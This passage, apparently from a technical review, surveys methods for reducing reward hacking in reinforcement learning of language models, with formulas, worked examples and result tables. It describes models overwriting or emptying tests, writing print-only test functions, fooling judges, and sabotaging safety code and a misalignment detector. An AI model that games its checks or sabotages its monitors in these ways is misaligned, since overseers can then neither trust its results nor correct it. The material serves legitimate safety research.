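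$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[v>0] & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

with α = 0.1. The bonus goes to answers that satisfy at least one constraint and are about as natural a reply as the model used to give. Answers above ℓ₁ earn nothing, because text can also be too predictable. (If ℓ₀ happens to exceed ℓ₁, there is no bonus, and only answers above ℓ₁ lose their reward.)

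Over the five configurations, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction to 34.64%, and quality stayed at 4.59. The gain in constraint satisfaction was less than half of that from training on the verifier's reward alone. On three other benchmarks, which use written criteria instead of programs, models trained with CALIF beat their untrained versions in 40 of 45 comparisons, while models trained on the verifier's reward alone did so in 14.

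Tests on Qwen3-1.7B show what each part of the formula contributes.

| Reward | Constraints satisfied | Quality | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.44% | 2.16 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67% | 3.51 | 780 |
| Bonus that grows with likelihood | 36.78% | 1.91 | 1,677 |

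The last row is an example of a shaping term becoming a new loophole. When the researchers rewarded likelihood directly, the model wrote long, repetitive text that was easy to predict, and quality fell below the level reached with the verifier alone.

The size of the bonus hardly mattered. Every α from 0.001 to 1.0 improved constraint satisfaction and kept quality at about its original level. Even a small bonus was enough, probably because of GRPO's normalisation, since the bonus is the only difference between answers that satisfy all their constraints. The upper limit doesn't depend on α.

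However, an empty answer that passes still earns the full verifier reward, while an honest answer that satisfies none of the constraints earns 0, so training favours the empty answer when the model can't meet the constraints honestly. That may be why quality fell by 0.28 points on prompts where the untrained model had failed the check and the CALIF model passed. With the verifier's reward alone, quality fell by 2.05 points.

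CALIF needs only one extra pass of the original model over each answer, and no judge. Yoon and colleagues also tried giving the bonus to answers that a language-model judge rated highly. With a stronger model as the judge, quality was slightly higher than under CALIF, but the answers met fewer constraints. The likelihood measure suits exploits that leave the answer out, but a developer could not simply transfer it to test tampering, since a program that overwrites its tests may consist mostly of ordinary code.

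### Bounded rewards

In training from human preferences, a learned reward model gives scores with no fixed upper limit, and very high scores often go to bad answers. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend squeezing the score into the range from 0 to 1 with

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

where σ is the sigmoid function and r_ref is the score of a reference answer. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO, an algorithm that uses a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. After one pass through the data, the model with bounded rewards beat its starting version in 70.8% of comparisons adjusted for length, and the model with raw scores in 0.1%. But the best checkpoint from each run did about equally well, so the method mainly kept a good model from getting worse. The effect was smaller under GRPO, which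 has no critic for extreme rewards to disturb.

A verifier that returns 0 or 1 already gives a bounded reward. The sigmoid replaces these with two other values, but GRPO's normalisation produces the same advantages, so an exploit that earns 1 is reinforced as strongly as before. Bounding can change the result once a penalty adds a third value. In the earlier group of one correct answer, four wrong ones and three exploits that each earn −5, the sigmoid with r_ref = 0 widens the gap in advantage between correct and wrong answers from 0.39 to 0.85. Setting the penalty to −1 instead of using the sigmoid widens the gap further.

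## Methods that leave the reward unchanged

Most of the methods described so far change a rollout's reward, and most need a detector. A developer without a good detector can leave the reward alone and limit how far the model moves from its starting behaviour, or change the prompts or training data. These measures can also back up a detector that stops working partway through training. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, cite cases in which models fooled a judge by impersonating it or bypassed it through their actions in the environment.

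### The KL penalty and its cost to learning

The usual way to keep a model near its starting point is the KL penalty. It measures the distance between the trained model π and a reference model π_ref, normally a copy from before training, as

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

where x runs over all possible responses. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times this distance, so the coefficient β sets the price of moving away. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on models that generate images, gives the policy that is best under this trade-off:

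$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here r(x) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response's new probability is its old probability times a factor that depends only on its reward.

In the overwrite-tests environment, the reward for a pass is 3 higher than for a failure, and about 0.09% of responses are initially exploits. The table applies the formula to three problems that the starting model solves 0%, 1% and 20% of the time.

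| β | Exploits, problem never solved | Correct, problem solved 1% | Correct, problem solved 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2% | 2.7% | 40% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 17% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 75% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 92% | 99.6% |

A coefficient of 1 keeps exploits below 2% on the problem the model can't solve, but it also stops the model from learning most of what it could on the problem it rarely solves. Developers often choose much lower values. Ward and colleagues set β to 0.05 for their smallest model and to zero for Qwen3-8B. At 0.05, a rise in exploits from 0.09% to 79% on an unsolvable problem adds 5.0 to the KL distance and so costs 0.25, while the average reward goes up by 2.4. (GRPO rescales rewards before the update, so the values of β in the table are not thresholds to copy.)

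The formula also shows that no value of β favors honest solutions over exploits. Both earn the same reward, so their probabilities grow by the same factor and the ratio between them doesn't change. On problems that the model often solves, exploits start out much less likely than honest solutions, and they remain so. But the formula treats each problem separately, whereas in a real model an exploit learned on unsolvable problems can spread to the rest.

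Wong and colleagues used a KL penalty in all their coding runs, but every run on the standard problems with no other countermeasure ended in hacking. *ODIN* (2024) studied chat models that learn to write long answers because a learned reward model favours length. A larger KL coefficient kept the answers from growing too long, but the models stayed closer to their starting point and did worse in comparisons of answer quality.

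Some training programs periodically replace the reference model with the current one so that learning can continue. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that each replacement applies the factor exp(r/β) again, so k stages have the same optimum as a single stage with a coefficient of β/k. Resetting the reference three times, for four stages in all, therefore cuts the penalty's eventual strength to a quarter. Yet in the paper's experiments with a learned reward model, training with resets reached a higher true reward than a single stage did, at a similar level of proxy reward. The optimum can't explain this difference, which probably comes from the path that training takes. The paper's alternative to the KL penalty, gradient regularisation, acts on that path by discouraging large gradients.

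### Charging more for rare behaviour

A KL penalty charges surprisingly little when a very rare behaviour becomes common. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) recommends replacing it with the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_x \frac{\pi(x)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)} - 1$$

If exploits rise from 0.09% to 79% of responses, the KL distance is 5.0 and the χ² distance is about 690. If correct answers rise from 20% to 79%, the KL distance is 0.80 and the χ² distance is 2.2. The KL penalty is therefore about six times as large for the rise in exploits as for the rise in correct answers, while the χ² penalty is over 300 times as large.

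The argument for χ² starts from a definition of reward hacking. A proxy reward is useful because it correlates with the true reward on responses from the reference model, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy breaks that correlation. If ρ is the correlation under the reference model, and each reward is in units of its standard deviation there, then

$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{gain in proxy reward} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

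*A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk on the same work, explains that this is useful because the developer can't observe the left side but can optimise the right side, where any positive value guarantees that the true reward has improved.

For a starting model that solves 20% of problems and exploits the loophole in 0.09% of responses, ρ = 0.997. If training raises correct answers to 79% and leaves the exploit rate unchanged, the bound guarantees a gain of 1.37 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 1.48. If training instead ends with 79% exploits and 14% correct answers, the proxy reward rises even more, but χ² is so large that the right side of the bound falls to −0.15, which is almost exactly the true change.

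This method has two drawbacks. Setting the right strength for the penalty requires an estimate of ρ, which in turn requires correctly labelled responses from the starting model, and exploits may appear in only one in a thousand of them. The divergence also depends on how rare a response was under the starting model, whether or not the response is honest. Reinforcing a correct solution that the starting model found once in a thousand attempts is therefore penalized as much as reinforcing an equally rare exploit, so the penalty hinders learning most on the hardest problems.

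*Correlated Proxies* also compares occupancy measures, which describe how often an agent reaches each situation and what it does there, instead of the probabilities of single actions. The two comparisons are equivalent when a model writes one response and stops, but they can differ when an agent works in many steps. For example, an agent that becomes slightly more likely to open a folder containing the tests has changed the probability of one action a little, but it may spend the rest of the episode in situations that the reference model almost never reached. In the paper's tests across five environments, one of them training from human preferences, the method prevented hacking better than existing regularisation.

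### Regularising only the prompt

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* keeps the model close to its starting point in one place only. A language model computes a prediction of the next token at every position, including the positions inside the prompt, although it writes text only after the prompt ends. Prompt KL regularisation adds the following term to the training loss:

$$\lambda \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{prompt}} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x_{<t}),\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

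The term compares the two models' predictions for each prompt token, given the tokens before it. It doesn't apply to the response, so the model can change its answers as much as needed to increase the reward. On three reward-hacking tasks of different sizes, hack rates stayed below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training. True accuracy matched or exceeded that of standard training.

An ordinary KL penalty holds back honest learning along with exploits. The proposed explanation for why prompt KL regularisation avoids this is that a model learns to hack partly by changing how it represents the task, and that it doesn't need such a change to get better at the task itself. Two experiments support this explanation. In one, adding steering vectors to a model's activations gave better combinations of hack rate and accuracy at the prompt tokens than at the response tokens. In the other,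 copying prompt activations from one model into another could either transfer hacking or reduce it.

The method also takes little extra compute. The prompts don't change during training, so the program could compute the reference model's predictions once and store them. But two models can make the same predictions about a prompt and still differ in their internal activations, so enough optimization pressure might change how a model represents the task without changing those predictions. Small tasks and short runs leave little opportunity for this, and training larger models for longer would be a harder test.

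### Forbidding the exploit

A developer can also influence how the model interprets the task by changing the prompt, most simply by forbidding the exploit. Khalifa and colleagues tried this on the same model as their penalties, appending either a milder or a stricter instruction not to modify the tests. Both versions suppressed hacking faster than the penalties did, but the true reward fell to zero with the stricter version and settled near 40% with the milder one.

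When the true reward is zero and exploits are rare, nearly every rollout fails the test. GRPO then has little signal to learn from, so the model may be unable to recover. The cause of the initial drop is unclear, but the task format may have contributed. The model must return a copy of the test file with every answer, and a strict warning about that file could conflict with this requirement.

Prohibiting an exploit in the prompt also leaves the incentive in place. A model that breaks the rule and passes still earns the full reward, so training reinforces both the exploit and disobedience to the prompt.

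### Asking for the exploit during training

Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and leaves it out when the model is in use. For example, to keep a model from learning to hack test cases, the training prompt can tell it to hard-code the solution so that the tests pass. Because the prompt requests the exploit, training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour, so the model should solve tasks honestly once the request is removed. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method in four settings with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates a fixed set of answers.

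This method is harder to use in reinforcement learning because the model produces its own training examples. Asking the model for exploits makes them common from the start, which leaves fewer honest solutions to learn from.

*Steering RL Training* tried several such prompts in the overwrite-tests environment. One told the model that its only objective was to pass the evaluation tests. Another presented the problem as part of a search for flaws in the environment and asked the model to exploit any it noticed. In some conditions, the prompt also described the loophole exactly. In a successful run, the model would hack throughout training and stop when the prompt was removed.

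All but one of the runs hacked during training. After the researchers removed the prompt, some models had low hack rates, while others had learned the exploit almost completely. Combining the first prompt with the exact description of the loophole gave the best protection, but it also reduced coding performance the most and requires the developer to know the loophole in advance.

In Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues found that inoculation nearly eliminated hacking once they removed the request to hack. But the true reward fell early in training and only partly recovered, so penalties preserved more of the model's skill.

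Ward and colleagues also used inoculation with Qwen3-8B in Countdown-Code, choosing the best of several prompts. Inoculation reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it. They then tested the trained models on two other sets of programming tasks with editable tests. The table gives the share of responses with any kind of hack and the average task performance.

| Training in Countdown-Code | HumanEval hack rate | HumanEval performance | LeetCode hack rate | LeetCode performance |
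|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 60.5% | 11.5% | 28.7% |
| No countermeasure | 29.2% | 44.6% | 62.9% | 19.5% |
| Reward penalty | 7.4% | 70.7% | 39.3% | 25.5% |
| Inoculation prompting | 6.0% | 61.1% | 24.8% | 26.3% |
| Preventative steering | 18.0% | 36.3% | 42.6% | 19.0% |
| GRAFT | 1.2% | 68.9% | 9.9% | 31.3% |

Preventative steering applies the same idea to the model's activations. During training, the researchers add a vector that points from honest responses towards hacking ones, and remove it afterwards. The method performed poorly here. Inoculation had a lower average hack rate on LeetCode than the penalty, whose detector had a deliberate blind spot. However, each average comes from three runs that varied so much that the difference could be due to chance.

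Inoculation did much better when Ward and colleagues closed the loophole on half of the prompts and said so in those prompts. It then matched GRAFT in both hack rate and task performance, probably because the model could hack on every prompt with the loophole and still practise the real task on the others. Developers who use inoculation should therefore mix in tasks known to be safe, if any are available.

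In recontextualisation, a variant of inoculation described by Ward and colleagues, the program samples rollouts with the ordinary prompt and adds the request for exploits only when it computes the update. The request therefore doesn't make exploits more frequent during sampling, but the model is still trained as if each exploit were a response to that request. This should leave more honest rollouts to learn from than inoculation does. However, the update concerns the probability of a response under a prompt that didn't produce it. If the two prompts differ greatly, the update could be less reliable, especially for honest solutions, which the added request makes less likely.

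### When hacking spreads to other behaviour

Inoculation is also meant to stop hacking from turning into wider misbehaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in 2025, in training environments like those the company uses for its own models. Models that had learned to hack later sabotaged safety-related code, and a penalty with perfect labels limited the spread to other misbehaviour. The Decoder describes one model that produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, probably to avoid detection. Training on human feedback only partly repaired the behaviour. The model seemed aligned in ordinary chat but remained misaligned in programming tasks, so a developer who tests only conversations would miss the problem.

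The researchers then changed the prompt to tell the model that reward hacking was acceptable. According to their paper, as quoted in *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), this significantly reduced the wider misbehaviour on all their evaluations. It worked whether the model had learned about the exploits from synthetic documents or from its prompt. It could also reduce hacking after the permission was removed. The Decoder reports that strict prompts against hacking made models more likely to sabotage work and lie.

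These results fit the idea that what a model learns from a rewarded exploit depends on the prompt. If the prompt forbids exploits, a model rewarded for one learns that breaking instructions earns reward. The same exploit follows instructions if the prompt permits it, so the model has less bad conduct to generalise from.

Permitting hacks in the prompt can be worthwhile even if it doesn't lower the hack rate. *Steering RL Training* measured hacking and coding skill but not wider misbehaviour, so its disappointing results with inoculation don't contradict Anthropic's. A developer who can't remove an exploit may still want to use a permissive prompt to limit wider misbehaviour, and should at least avoid strictly prohibiting a hack that training rewards.

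### Removing exploits from the fine-tuning data

The most successful measure in Countdown-Code was removing the exploits, which made up 1.2% of the imitation training data, before reinforcement learning began. When Khalifa and colleagues then repeated the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero throughout and the true reward rose to about 0.78, higher than in any other condition, including all the penalties.

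This filter needs a reliable check of correctness, but only once, for a fixed set of answers. A developer can therefore use checks that would be too slow to run on every rollout, such as a large set of extra tests or a review by a strong model.

To test how much a partial clean-up would help, the researchers built sets of 2,000 answers containing 5%, 10% or 20% exploits and trained three smaller models on them before reinforcement learning.

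| Model | Final hack rate, 5% exploits | Final hack rate, 10% or 20% exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80% | about 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | 45–52% |

Having fewer exploits in the data always delayed hacking, but it substantially lowered the final hacking rate in only one model. For Llama-3.2-3B, a filter that cut exploits from 20% of the data to 5% would only have delayed hacking, so the filter has to catch nearly all exploits.

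Data without exploits can't help when the model discovers the exploit by itself, as Qwen3-4B did in the overwrite-tests environment. Removing exploits from the data keeps the model from learning them there, which matters most for exploits that it would rarely produce on its own.

The same reasoning applies to the environments. In a 2026 account of security incidents involving its models, Anthropic writes that it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. It adds that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

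### Easier problems

Developers can also choose problems that the model is more likely to solve. Wong and colleagues made two easier training sets of the same size by replacing some of their standard problems. The starting model solved 20% of the standard set, 38% of the medium set and 49% of the easy set. Hacking occurred in all the untreated runs on the standard set but in only 60% of those on the easy set, where it began about 70 steps later on average.

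With ten runs per set, chance would produce a gap as large as 100% against 60% about 9% of the time. The delay is stronger evidence (p < 0.001). Hacking also became less common on easier problems when the researchers combined them with probe or judge penalties. The easy set might only have delayed hacking until after training ended, so they extended those runs from 400 to 800 steps. Hack rates and performance hardly changed.

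Training on easier problems didn't seem to reduce the model's skill. Models trained on the easy set scored about 4 percentage points higher on the same test than those trained on the standard set, even among runs that hacked. In the biography environment, however, the easier data slightly weakened the effect of the probe.

Difficulty matters partly because of how GRPO calculates advantages. In a group of sixteen rollouts, an exploit has an advantage of +3.87 if it is the only rollout to earn the reward. If seven of the others solve the problem, the exploit's advantage falls to +1.00 and each honest solution also gets +1.00, so most of the reinforcement goes to honest solutions.

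### The three-phase rebound

Wu and Tang tested more directly whether a lack of reward from honest solutions causes hacking. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, the models they later used for Advantage Modification, on medium and hard LeetCode problems where the models could overwrite the tests. Without a countermeasure, both models went through the same three phases on all five seeds.

1. In roughly the first 10 steps, many rollouts replaced the test function, but most of these attempts failed. The new tests still contained real checks, and the model's own program couldn't pass them.
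2. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly stopped overwriting the tests and tried to solve the problems, with little success.
3. From about step 25, they returned to overwriting the tests, now with functions that only printed results and so could never fail. These exploits soon dominated training.

A developer who looked at the training record around step 20 might have concluded that the model had stopped hacking. Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts in the second phase taught the models what an acceptable output looks like, which made the later exploits more effective. A simpler possible explanation is that print-only tests were rare at first, and once a few succeeded, GRPO reinforced them strongly because almost nothing else earned the full reward.

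In the first of two experiments on the cause, the researchers switched to easy and medium problems. Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never reached the third phase. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of these problems, still returned to hacking. Whether a model returns to hacking therefore depends on how hard the problems are for that model, so a developer should measure the model's solve rate instead of relying on a benchmark's difficulty labels.

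The second experiment kept the easier problems but capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update at 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10. The lower the cap, the sooner both models began to hack successfully. Since the problems were the same under every cap, this is good evidence that reward for honest solutions holds hacking back. It doesn't show exactly how, because the cap both removes successes that compete with exploits and slows the model's progress at programming, which makes later successes rarer.

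Other attempts to provide more reward for honest work have been less successful. Wong and colleagues also rewarded partly correct programs for each test they passed, which should help on problems the model can't fully solve, but the results were unclear.

A detector that mistakes a correct solution for a hack and screens it out removes that solution from the update, just as the cap does. On hard problems, where correct solutions are already scarce, frequent false alarms could cause the hacking that the detector was meant to prevent.
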